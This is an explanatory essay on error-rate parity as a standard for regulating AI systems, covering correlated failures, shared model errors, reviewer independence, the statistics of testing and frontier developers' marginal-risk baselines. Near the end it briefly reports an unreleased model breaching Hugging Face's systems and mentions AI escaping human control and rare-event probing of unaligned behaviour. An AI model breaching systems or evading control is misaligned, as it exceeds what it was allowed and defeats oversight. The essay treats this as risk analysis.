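Suppose Utah found that its prescription system made dangerous mistakes exactly as often as physicians do. Under parity, the system could take over renewals across the state, because parity limits only the error rate. It doesn't account for how many renewals the system handles, how much harm each mistake does, or whether the failures happen one at a time or all together.

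### More use, more failures

If dermatologists check 10,000 worrying moles a year and get 2% of them wrong, they make 200 mistakes. If an AI app gets only 1% wrong but is so cheap that people send it 100,000 photographs a year, it makes 1,000 mistakes. Total mistakes rise fivefold even though the error rate halves, because use grows tenfold.

Whether the extra mistakes count against the app depends on what the other 90,000 people would have done without it. If they would have ignored the mole, a missed cancer leaves them roughly where they were, unless false reassurance stops them from seeing a doctor later. Every cancer the app finds is a gain. If b is the benefit of a right answer and h the harm of a wrong one, an extra use is worth having when

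(1 − p) × b > p × h

At an error rate of 1%, the extra use would do net harm only if a wrong answer did more than 99 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

That sum is less persuasive when the benefit and the harm go to different people. Suppose a debt collector's staff send 10,000 demands a year, 2% of them to the wrong person, and an AI system sends 100,000, 1% of them to the wrong person. The collector now pursues 1,000 innocent people instead of 200, and those 1,000 gain nothing from the 99,000 correct demands. The mole app raises a milder version of this problem because people with false alarms join the queue for biopsies and delay patients who do have cancer.

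Growth can also change the error rate itself. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as Waymo expands to 15 American cities, its cars keep encountering situations that their software wasn't prepared for. A rate measured in the first few cities may underestimate the rate in later ones.

### When failures come together

Two systems can fail equally often over a year and still differ greatly on their worst day. Suppose a group of hospitals makes N decisions a day, each wrong with probability p. Let r be the correlation between any two decisions, which is 0 if an error in one makes an error in the other no more likely, and 1 if they always fail together. The expected number of failures is Np whatever r is. The variance, which measures the spread around that number, adds up each decision's own variance and a further term for every pair:

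Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1) × r × p(1 − p) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

With N = 10,000 decisions a day and a failure rate of p = 0.01, the hospitals expect 100 failures a day. The standard deviation is about 10 when the correlation between failures is r = 0, and about 315 when r = 0.1. A modest correlation has such a large effect because it applies to each of the about 50 million pairs of decisions.

| Pattern of failures | Ordinary day | Bad day | Average | Standard deviation |
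|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (r = 0) | 70 to 130 | Rarely above 130 | 100 | 10 |
| One bad day in 11 (r ≈ 0.1) | 0 | 1,100 | 100 | 315 |
| Every decision fails one day in 1,000 (r ≈ 0.1) | 90 | 10,000 | 100 | 315 |

If the hospitals' staff can correct 150 errors a day, independent failures will rarely cause lasting harm. In the second row, about 950 errors go uncorrected on each bad day, and in the third row 9,850 do. The second and third rows have almost the same correlation (r), so a regulator can't use it alone to work out how bad the worst day will be.

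Insurers rely on the law of large numbers, which keeps the total loss from many independent risks close to its average. If the hospitals made a million decisions a day, the standard deviation would be only 1% of the average if errors were independent, but still about 315% if r = 0.1. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list independent losses among six conditions that make a risk insurable in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*. They think the clearest new threat to independence is that so many companies build on the same few foundation models, since one model's failure could lead to claims from many customers at once. According to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could absorb one $400 million loss, but not a thousand or more claims that all stem from the same AI provider's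 mistake.

Nobody knows how large such a loss might be. Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes a scenario in which a severe AI event causes about $100 billion in direct losses. The scenario comes from AIUC, which sells insurance for AI agents and so benefits from worry about these losses. But other insurers are acting on similar fears, and a standard policy form issued in January 2026 lets them exclude injury and damage caused by generative AI.

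The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warns that a weakness common to widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice loans. Each bank's model might be as accurate as the loan officers it replaced, so a regulator who examines one firm at a time can miss the problem. The banks have little reason to fix it. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that a shared scoring rule can be the best choice for each user and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judges would.

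### Evidence that AI models share errors

Buyers could avoid much of this risk by using several suppliers if different companies' models failed on different cases. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested more than 350 models. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but the most accurate models shared many errors even when different companies had built them on different designs.

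This agreement is less surprising than the comparison with chance suggests. Exam writers make some wrong options tempting, so two people who both answer incorrectly will often choose the same option too. The 60% measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both fail. It is not a value of r, which depends on how often the models fail together.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested whether polling several models improves accuracy. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority didn't always choose the right answer. Weak models outvoting strong ones may explain part of the shortfall. Shared mistakes probably explain much of the rest, since models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

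Forecasting gives a figure closer to r. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 in typical groups of people. An unexpected event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, which could explain part of both correlations. The study compared different forecasters' errors on the same question, while the hospitals' r compares errors on different patients. The models are also old, though Kim and colleagues' results give no reason to expect better models to make more independent errors.

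Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for a job. When every firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had picked applicants at random. But some applicants are unsuited to the job and every firm should reject them, so shared rejections are not always errors. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that a shared algorithm makes anyone more likely to be rejected everywhere. It accepts, however, that several algorithms provide more information than one if the single algorithm is no better than the others.

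### One fault in every copy

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a routine update to Windows computers that ran its software. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) explains that the software expected 20 input fields, but the update supplied 21. As a result, the software tried to read memory out of bounds and the computers crashed. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines. The fault wasn't an AI error, but any AI system that receives automatic updates could fail in the same way.

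A fault shared by every copy of a system doesn't always make them all fail at once. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 driverless taxis to fix their software after at least 13 instances of cars driving into closed freeway work zones, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis after cars drive into closed highway work zones* (2026). ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports that all the recalled cars had the fault. But a car could fail only when it reached a closed work zone, so the failures came one at a time and Waymo could act after the first few. CrowdStrike's update, by contrast, reached millions of computers within about an hour.

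A single cause can also make many driverless taxis fail at once. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go taxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, and some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). 凤凰网's Chinese-language column *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) attributes the stoppage to lost contact with the company's cloud computers and reports several rear-end collisions. Baidu had not published the cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

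Apollo Go's average record may still be good. Baidu's chief executive says driverless taxis are about ten times safer than human drivers, and Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026) reports that the service has driven more than 390 million kilometres. A hundred stoppages over that distance is one per 3.9 million kilometres. They would have been a nuisance if scattered over several years. But they happened together and jammed major roads, and China stopped issuing new permits for such cars, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026).

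Human errors aren't independent either. Nurses who use the same misprinted dosing chart will give the same wrong dose, and a night shift gets tired at about the same time. The fair baseline for r is therefore the human figure, not zero. If the hospitals' human staff had r = 0.01, their standard deviation would be 100 failures a day. An AI system with r = 0.1 would triple that spread, which is a serious increase but much smaller than the thirtyfold increase over independent errors.

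A company can also correct a machine's fault in every copy, as Waymo set out to do after its cars passed stopped school buses. This is a large advantage when the fault is easy to find and the repair works. But the process can be slow. Apollo Go took about four months to resume even limited service in Wuhan. CrowdStrike caused its crash by sending software to every machine at once, so a company that relies on fast repairs needs to try each one on a small part of the fleet first.

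### Rare large losses and unfamiliar mistakes

A company's clerks might make 10,000 payments a month and get 100 wrong, at an average cost of $500 per error. An AI system might also get 100 wrong a month, at a cost of $100 each, but about once in 100 months it would send $10 million to a fraudster.

| | Clerks | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 1% | 1% |
| Cost in an ordinary month | $50,000 | $10,000 |
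| Average monthly cost, including the rare loss | $50,000 | $110,000 |

The error rates are equal, but the AI system does more than twice as much damage as the clerks. A one-year trial would probably give the opposite impression, because there is an 89% chance that the rare loss wouldn't happen in that time. The system would then appear to do a fifth as much damage as the clerks.

Machines also make some errors that people hardly ever make. If the column's account of Wuhan is right, the taxis stopped in traffic because they had lost a data connection. A human driver whose phone loses its signal keeps going or pulls over. China's draft safety standard would require automated cars to handle a lost connection by themselves.

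Errors that people would not make can do extra harm because existing safeguards were designed for human mistakes. Pharmacies store drugs with similar names apart because staff confuse them, but this doesn't stop a model from confusing two unrelated pills under a certain light. But an odd mistake can also be easier to catch. A pharmacist would immediately question a label that told the patient to take 400 tablets a day.

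### Reviewers who miss the same cases

Hospitals and companies often answer these worries by having a person check the AI system's work. How much that helps depends on which errors the person misses. Suppose 90% of tumours are easy to see and 10% are hard, and that an AI system misses 1% of the easy ones and half of the hard ones, or 5.9% in all. A radiologist misses the same proportion of each. If they both miss the same quarter of the hard tumours, about 2.5% of all tumours go undetected. That is seven times the 0.35% that they would both miss if their errors were independent.

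A second radiologist misses 10% of tumours, easy and hard alike. This radiologist is worse than the first but much more useful as a reviewer, because the pair would miss only 0.59%. Dung and Mai make the same point about methods for keeping advanced AI safe in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025). Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if they were independent, but once in ten if they were perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable safeguard that fails in different circumstances.

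A reviewer who sees the AI system's answer first may also lean towards it, which makes the reviewer's errors more like the system's. Using a second AI model as the reviewer can also let errors through. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it themselves.

### Repairing a parity rule

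A regulator could keep parity and add conditions to it. The one that almost every parity rule needs is a severity-weighted limit, which compares harm instead of counting errors:

Σ p(AI, i) × s(i) ≤ k × Σ p(incumbent, i) × s(i)

Here i is a type of failure, such as a small overpayment or a large fraud, and s(i) is its average severity. The payment system would fail at k = 1, because it costs $11 per payment and the clerks cost $5. A trial may never include the rare loss, so the regulator should also limit how much the system can lose at once. If a clerk had to approve every payment above $10,000, the company might keep most of the savings and remove most of the danger.

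A cap on total harm suits cases where the people harmed are not the ones who benefit. If the debt collector could wrongly pursue no more than 200 people a year, as before, the AI system could send 20,000 letters at its 1% error rate. To send 100,000, the collector would have to cut the rate to 0.2%. The same cap would be a mistake for the mole app because it would deny 80,000 people a check, and most of them would be better off with one.

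When many people depend on one model or supplier, the regulator also needs a limit on common-cause failure. For example, it could allow more than 500 failures on at most one day in 10,000. Of the three systems in the hospital example, only the independent one would meet this limit. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026) derives a threshold for shared use in agriculture by weighing each farm's own errors against the combined effects of errors that many farms share. Its results depend on assumed values for those effects, so the method is more useful than any particular threshold.

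American nuclear regulators use a version that doesn't require anyone to estimate r. The NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* requires applicants who want to install digital controls to analyse each plausible common-cause failure. If one would add significantly to the risk and the applicant can't show that other measures deal with it, the plant must have a different backup, and the applicant must document why the same fault is unlikely to disable both the controls and the backup. Under this test, a human reviewer would count as a backup for a hospital's AI system only if the hospital had evidence that the reviewer catches what the system misses. The hospital would also have to keep enough staff who can do the work by hand during a complete outage, which would use up some of the savings from the AI system.

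## Whether the two error rates can be measured well enough

Setting a target based on an existing system's error rate requires measuring both that rate and the AI system's, and either measurement can be too uncertain to support a decision. Testing can establish the AI system's rate when failures are fairly common, but it becomes impractical when they are very rare. The existing system's rate can be uncertain even for common errors if nobody recorded them properly.

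### The rule of three

Suppose a system completes n independent trials without a failure. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The highest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the upper bound is

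p ≈ 3/n

An AI system that filled 7,500 bottles without an error would therefore have an error rate of at most 4 in 10,000, the background rate for pharmacies in England and Wales. Showing a tenfold improvement would take 75,000 bottles without an error. A chain that fills ten million prescriptions a year could run that test in three days if someone checked every bottle.

Road deaths are much rarer. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives a required distance of 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 test cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Waymo's taxis have now covered almost that distance, but a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. For aviation's limit of 10^-9 failures per flight hour, the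 rule requires three billion hours without a failure, which is more than 300 years of continuous flying by 1,000 aircraft.

### Why a small improvement is hard to prove

To show that a car is safer than human drivers, a developer has to distinguish its death rate from theirs, which takes more data the closer the two rates are. Let H be the human rate and A the fraction by which the car improves on it. For 95% confidence, and an 80% chance that the test will detect the improvement, Kalra and Paddock's formula comes to

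miles needed ≈ 6.2 × (1 − A) ÷ (A² × H)

Because A is squared, halving the improvement roughly quadruples the distance. Kalra and Paddock also suggested a non-inferiority test, which a car could pass even if it were slightly worse than human drivers. The table shows the results of their formula for a margin of 20%.

| What the test must show | Car's true death rate | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Safer than human drivers | 5% lower | 215 billion |
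| Safer than human drivers | 20% lower | 11 billion |
| No more than 20% worse | 20% lower | 2.8 billion |
| No more than 20% worse | The same | 14 billion |

A car that is 20% safer needs a quarter as much driving to show rough parity as to prove an improvement, because its true rate is twice as far from the limit for parity as from the limit for improvement.

The formula relies on a normal distribution, which *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises as inaccurate when crashes are few. For a car that is 90% safer, the formula gives a test distance of only 70 million miles. Human drivers would average less than one death over that distance, so even a perfect record would prove little. The 275 million miles from the rule of three is the better minimum. Common failures are much easier to study. Kalra and Paddock found that demonstrating a 20% reduction in injuries would take 161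 million miles, about a seventieth of the distance needed for the same reduction in deaths.

### Why testing can't establish ultra-low failure rates

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight system whose allowed probability of failure is 10^-9 on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the average wait for a single failure would be 1.1 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Engineers have looked for ways to avoid such long tests.

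A developer might instead extrapolate from how much each repair improves the software. In one experimental program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight system's target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. However, an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson with 27 versions of one program found far more joint failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Better programs might fail more independently, but testing can't confirm it. Suppose each version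 fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours, which is 1,000 times more often than if their failures were independent. A 100-year test would probably still show no joint failure. Multiplying the error rates of an AI system and its reviewer also assumes that their failures are independent.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, also considered evidence from a system's structure and from good engineering practice. They concluded that combining several kinds of evidence lets a developer justify a stronger claim, but not one as strong as these limits require. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding category of software, but acknowledges that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate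 ultra-high reliability.

Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system handles only one input a month and engineers can test ten inputs a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. Flight computers handle inputs too often to benefit, but some AI systems could. A model that advises a hospital on a few rare operations each month could work through centuries' worth of cases in a day, if the hospital had enough realistic cases and knew the right answers.

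### What earlier evidence can add

The rule of three does not use anything known about a system before the test. Bayesian methods start from a degree of confidence based on design reviews, simulations or similar products, and update it as results arrive. In one cautious version, conservative Bayesian inference, the developer states only part of their initial belief, and the calculation uses the least favourable details consistent with it.

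Suppose the earlier evidence justifies 90% confidence that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate H. The method puts that 90% at exactly 0.1H and the other 10% just above H. After n miles without a death, the odds that the car is at least as safe as human drivers are

(0.9 ÷ 0.1) × e^(0.9 × H × n)

A developer who starts with 90% confidence needs about 76 million miles, instead of 275 million, to reach 95% confidence (odds of 19 to 1). A developer who starts with only 50% confidence needs about 300 million. For the aviation limit, starting with 90% confidence would reduce the three billion hours to about 830 million, which is still impractical.

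These savings depend on the starting confidence, so a regulator needs to check where that confidence came from. The calculation also assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same throughout. A researcher who had reworked RAND's problem in this way conceded in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to a safety engineers' mailing list, that such assumptions are normally wrong. They still thought the calculation useful, because a claim that fails even under ideal conditions is certainly too optimistic.

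### When the human rate is uncertain

RAND's calculations treat the error rate of human drivers as exactly known, which Kalra and Paddock acknowledge is optimistic. Drivers reported 190 crashes per 100 million miles, but an estimate that includes unreported crashes is 382. If an automated fleet drove 100 million miles and recorded all 270 of its crashes, its crash rate would be higher than the human rate by the first figure and lower by the second.

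| Human baseline | Human crashes | Automated crashes | Rate ratio | Result under parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes only | 190 | 270 | 1.42 | Fails |
| Including unreported crashes | 382 | 270 | 0.71 | Passes |

The fleet's crash rate is either 42% higher or 29% lower than that of human drivers, depending on which estimate of the human rate is used. More driving by the fleet wouldn't resolve this, because the 95% interval for its crash count, roughly 240 to 300, already excludes the counts implied by both human estimates. The regulator would learn more by paying for a better study of human crashes.

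In medicine and law, people may disagree about whether an answer was wrong. Suppose experts prepare an answer key for 1,000 yes-or-no cases and get 50 of them wrong. An AI system makes 20 mistakes, none of them on those 50 cases, so it is marked wrong 70 times, for its 20 mistakes and the 50 right answers that the experts missed. A doctor trained in the same tradition as the experts makes 40 mistakes but shares 30 of them with the key. The doctor is marked wrong only 30 times, for ten real mistakes and 20 right answers that the experts missed. The AI system therefore appears to have made more than twice as many mistakes as the doctor, although it actually made half as many.

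The two error rates may come from different tasks. Utah's prescription system passed 28% of requests to a physician. Suppose those are the harder requests, and that physicians make mistakes on 5% of them and on 1% of the rest, or 2.1% overall. If the AI system makes mistakes on 1.5% of the requests it keeps, its error rate is lower than the physicians' overall rate but 50% higher than their rate on the same requests. Motorcycles create a similar problem for driving comparisons. Their death rate per mile is about 20 times the overall rate, so including them in the human baseline makes it easier for an automated car to pass.

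### MARIA and comparisons without correct answers

Sometimes there is no answer key. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, distinguish four reasons:

- The answer is unknowable, as when a judge detains someone who might have behaved well on bail.
- It arrives too late, as when a supplier's fraud surfaces years after a contract.
- It costs too much to establish.
- An organisation could collect it but chooses not to.

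Their method estimates marginal risk by comparing the AI system with the incumbent in up to three ways. Predictability tests check whether each gives the same answer when a question is repeated or reworded. Capability tests cover measures such as speed, benchmark scores and agreement with human reviewers. In the third kind, the two compete in games, such as trying to persuade each other. One system ranks above the other only if it is at least as good on every chosen measure and better on at least one. Otherwise they count as incomparable.

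Chen and colleagues tried the first stages on an organisation that scores applications from 1 to 5. Two people normally score each application, and a third steps in if their totals differ too much. When an AI system replaced one of the two, its scores were stable when repeated but slightly more sensitive to wording. It agreed with people less than people agreed with each other, and it may have favoured large vendors. They report no figures for these findings.

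None of these measures is an error rate. Low agreement with people, for instance, could mean that the AI system is worse or that it avoids their mistakes. A buyer would also want evidence for the case study's assumptions that the human process is tolerable and that the AI system adds no new kind of risk large enough to overwhelm existing safeguards.

To find the difference between the two error rates, experts need to check only the cases where the AI system and a human reviewer disagree. When the two give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the case doesn't change the difference. Suppose they disagree on 600 of 10,000 applications, and experts side with the AI system on 350 and the human on 250. The AI system's error rate is then one percentage point lower, and the experts had to examine only 6% of the cases. This method can test whether the AI system's error rate is as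 low as the human's, but it can't show that it is ten times lower, because the ratio also depends on how many errors the two share, and the experts haven't checked for those.

### Certifying a system against a public limit

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose an absolute target instead. A public authority first chooses an acceptable failure probability, δ, and a range of input changes, ε, that the system must tolerate, such as glare on a camera lens. The developer then tests whether the system meets the limit:

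1. Take an image that the network classifies correctly and make many randomly altered copies within the range ε.
2. For each copy, record the network's confidence in its strongest wrong answer.
3. Fit a normal curve to those scores and estimate how often the wrong answer would win.
4. Repeat this for many images, average the results and add a margin for sampling error.

The test doesn't require access to the network's internal workings, and anyone with access to the system can repeat it to challenge the certificate. On small networks where researchers could count the failures exactly, the test's estimates were within 1% of the true probabilities.

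A gap of 1% is little help in judging whether a system meets a limit of one in a billion, though. The normal curve lets a developer estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in the sample, but only if the scores follow that curve far into its tail. The formal guarantee doesn't apply when scores fail the check for this, and Levy and Perl report that language models' scores often fail it when the altered inputs contain typing errors.

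Levy and Perl illustrate the method with an automatic braking system and a limit of 10^-9 per hour, but they give no measured results. Their margin for sampling error comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one. Even if one image stood for one hour of driving, a margin of 10^-9 at 99% confidence would require about 2 × 10^18 images. The certificate also covers only part of the failure rate. It measures resistance to random disturbances, starting from images that the network already classifies correctly, so it leaves out any pedestrian whom the network misses in a clear picture.

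The proposal's first stage is easier to defend. If an authority must publish δ before testing begins, a developer can't choose a limit that its product happens to meet.

### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

Some failures are so harmful that a regulator would want to know their probability before one occurs. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* considers an AI engineering assistant that might, very rarely, suggest something catastrophic. Even billions of test questions might not produce such a suggestion. The center, an AI safety research group, hopes to calculate the probability from the network's internal structure. For example, if a catastrophe required 20 internal features to be active at once, and each was independently active 1% of the time, its probability would be 0.01^20, or 10^-40. As with the three voting programs, this estimate could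 be far too low if the features tended to occur together.

The center's latest result is for a much simpler problem. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied small networks with random weights. Their method approximates the distribution of signals in each layer, then uses the weights to work out the distribution in the next, without running the network on any inputs. Using about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary samples, it estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a typical error of under 30%. An event that rare would usually not appear in 5,695 samples.

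These networks had not been trained. The method's advantage over sampling also shrinks in deeper networks, and the center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the current code is often slower than sampling in practice. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the center's executive director gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The same post notes that nobody can yet predict from a current model's workings how often it will solve simple mathematics problems.

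Other researchers have made more progress with trained language models by using importance sampling, in which they alter the model so that a rare event becomes common, then correct for the change. If an altered model produces the event once in 100 runs, and each occurrence was ten million times less likely in the original, the original probability is one in a billion. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) tested this on more than 300 events, some as rare as 10^-9, in models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. For events rarer than 10^-7, in the settings easiest to verify, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling.

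*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method for estimating the probability of rare events without access to the model's internals. It treats a rare event as the last in a chain of increasingly severe ones. If one response in ten is mildly harmful, one in ten of those is worse, and so on for six steps, the probability of the worst is one in a million, but each step only requires finding something that happens one time in ten.

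Both methods could let researchers test a limit on a specific failure when ordinary sampling could not. But the researchers must first define the event and the inputs, so the estimate doesn't cover failures nobody thought to look for. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still at an early stage.

### Updates and changes of use

Each of these estimates applies only to one version of a system doing one kind of work. If a developer retrains a car's software after 275 million miles without a death, those miles alone no longer prove anything about the new version. Levy and Perl would require a new certificate after any material update or change in the conditions of use.

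Frequent updates limit how much reliability a developer can demonstrate. If a hospital checks 3,000 of a model's answers each month and the supplier replaces the model every month, a perfect record shows only that each version's error rate is below one in 1,000. Ten years of perfect records wouldn't lower that bound for the latest version. The problem is worse if the supplier doesn't tell the hospital about updates, because the hospital will unknowingly combine results from different versions.

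A change of use can change a system's error rate even when the software stays the same. Suppose a pill-recognition model misidentifies 0.1% of common pills and 10% of rare ones. In a pharmacy where 1% of pills are rare, its error rate is about 0.2%. In a specialist clinic where 20% are rare, it is about 2.1%, or about ten times as high.

The developer can still use some of the old evidence by running both versions on the same archived cases. If their answers differ on 0.1% of cases, the new version's error rate on that kind of case can be at most 0.1 percentage points higher. That increase is small if the limit is one error in 100, but if the limit is one in a million, it could be 1,000 times the limit. The developer would then have to examine the cases where the answers differ or test again from the beginning.

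## Advanced AI, where the baseline moves or does not exist

A pharmacy can count its errors before it installs an AI system and still use that count as a baseline a year later. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, rarely have such a stable baseline. Some of the dangers that worry them most, such as help with biological weapons, depend partly on what other AI models can already do, which can change within months. Another danger, an AI system escaping human control, has no earlier record.

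Developers deal with the moving baseline by estimating marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to what would exist without it. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) call this approach sensible in general, because a difference in risk is usually easier to estimate than a total. They worry mainly about the choice of baseline.

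### Four baselines for one model

Suppose a developer estimates how often a small team with basic scientific training would complete a key step in making a biological weapon. With the new model's help, the team would succeed 5% of the time. The added risk depends on what the team would otherwise have used:

| Baseline | Success rate without the new model | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 1% | 4 percentage points |
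| The best AI models of 2023 | 1.5% | 3.5 points |
| The company's previous model | 4% | 1 point |
| A competitor's best model | 4.8% | 0.2 points |

The team is equally dangerous in every row, but the added risk in the first row is 20 times that in the last. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, define a pre-AI baseline as a world without modern AI, such as one with only 2023 technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they used.

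One company can use both an older baseline and a current one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a danger threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it can replace experts whom a weapons team would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives a world with only the best 2023 models as an example of "otherwise". But when Anthropic decides whether to go ahead despite a high risk, the policy lets it consider competitors' current models, and that comparison can help to justify a release.

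### How small increases accumulate

Alaga and Chen warn that with a post-AI baseline, each model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. If five releases each add 10% to the risk, the total increase is

1.1^5 − 1 = 0.61, or 61%

The table starts from a 1% yearly risk of some disaster.

| Release | Risk afterwards | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
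| First | 1.10% | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 1.21% | 10% | 21% |
| Third | 1.33% | 10% | 33% |
| Fourth | 1.46% | 10% | 46% |
| Fifth | 1.61% | 10% | 61% |

As with chains of medical devices, a limit of 10% more risk than the latest model would allow all five releases, while a limit of 50% more risk than the starting point would block the fifth. If five companies each made five such releases, the risk would be almost 11 times its original level.

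In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) give a similar warning about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and the Chinese developer Z.AI. A company can withdraw a model it runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall downloaded copies, so a dangerous open-weight release permanently raises the post-AI baseline.

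Their framework recommends reviewing the release threshold periodically as capabilities grow, but it also recommends lighter evaluation for models well below the frontier, which could undermine that advice. A model that needed the strictest review in 2026 might qualify for a light one in 2028 because other models had overtaken it, even though it would be just as useful to a terrorist. The framework's red lines, outcomes it treats as unacceptable in any release, offer some protection against this.

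### Clauses that respond to competitors

Thirteen organisations had published frontier safety frameworks by October 2025, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six compared their own models with competitors', explicitly or implicitly. The table gives Anthropic's latest text and, for the other five, the text that GovAI examined.

| Company | Date of text | How other models affect the decision |
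|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Stronger safeguards depend partly on whether competitors have them |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | May relax safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | May adjust security if similar public models have weaker security |
| Meta | February 2025 | A model is critical only if the disaster would not happen without it |
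| Microsoft | February 2025 | Considers the capability a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Considers the help a model gives beyond public research and existing tools |

If two companies release models that could each help a terrorist carry out the same attack, Meta's test, read literally, has the odd consequence that neither model is critical, because the terrorist could use the other one.

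OpenAI attached four conditions to its clause. Before relaxing a safeguard, it would have to:

- confirm rigorously that the competitor's release had changed the risk
- acknowledge the change publicly
- judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework containing this clause as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the clause may change from its 2025 form. OpenAI had concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached its critical threshold for cybersecurity, and another unreleased model had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

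Anthropic has already changed how its safety standard depends on competitors. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". A clause let it lower the required safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Version 3.0 dropped the promise in February 2026. Anthropic now commits to keeping its existing protections whatever competitors do, but it presents many stronger ones as recommendations for the whole industry. It will delay development to meet a higher standard if it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to start from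 a high standard, which it could lower if competitors were careless, and now starts from a lower one, which it can raise if they are careful.

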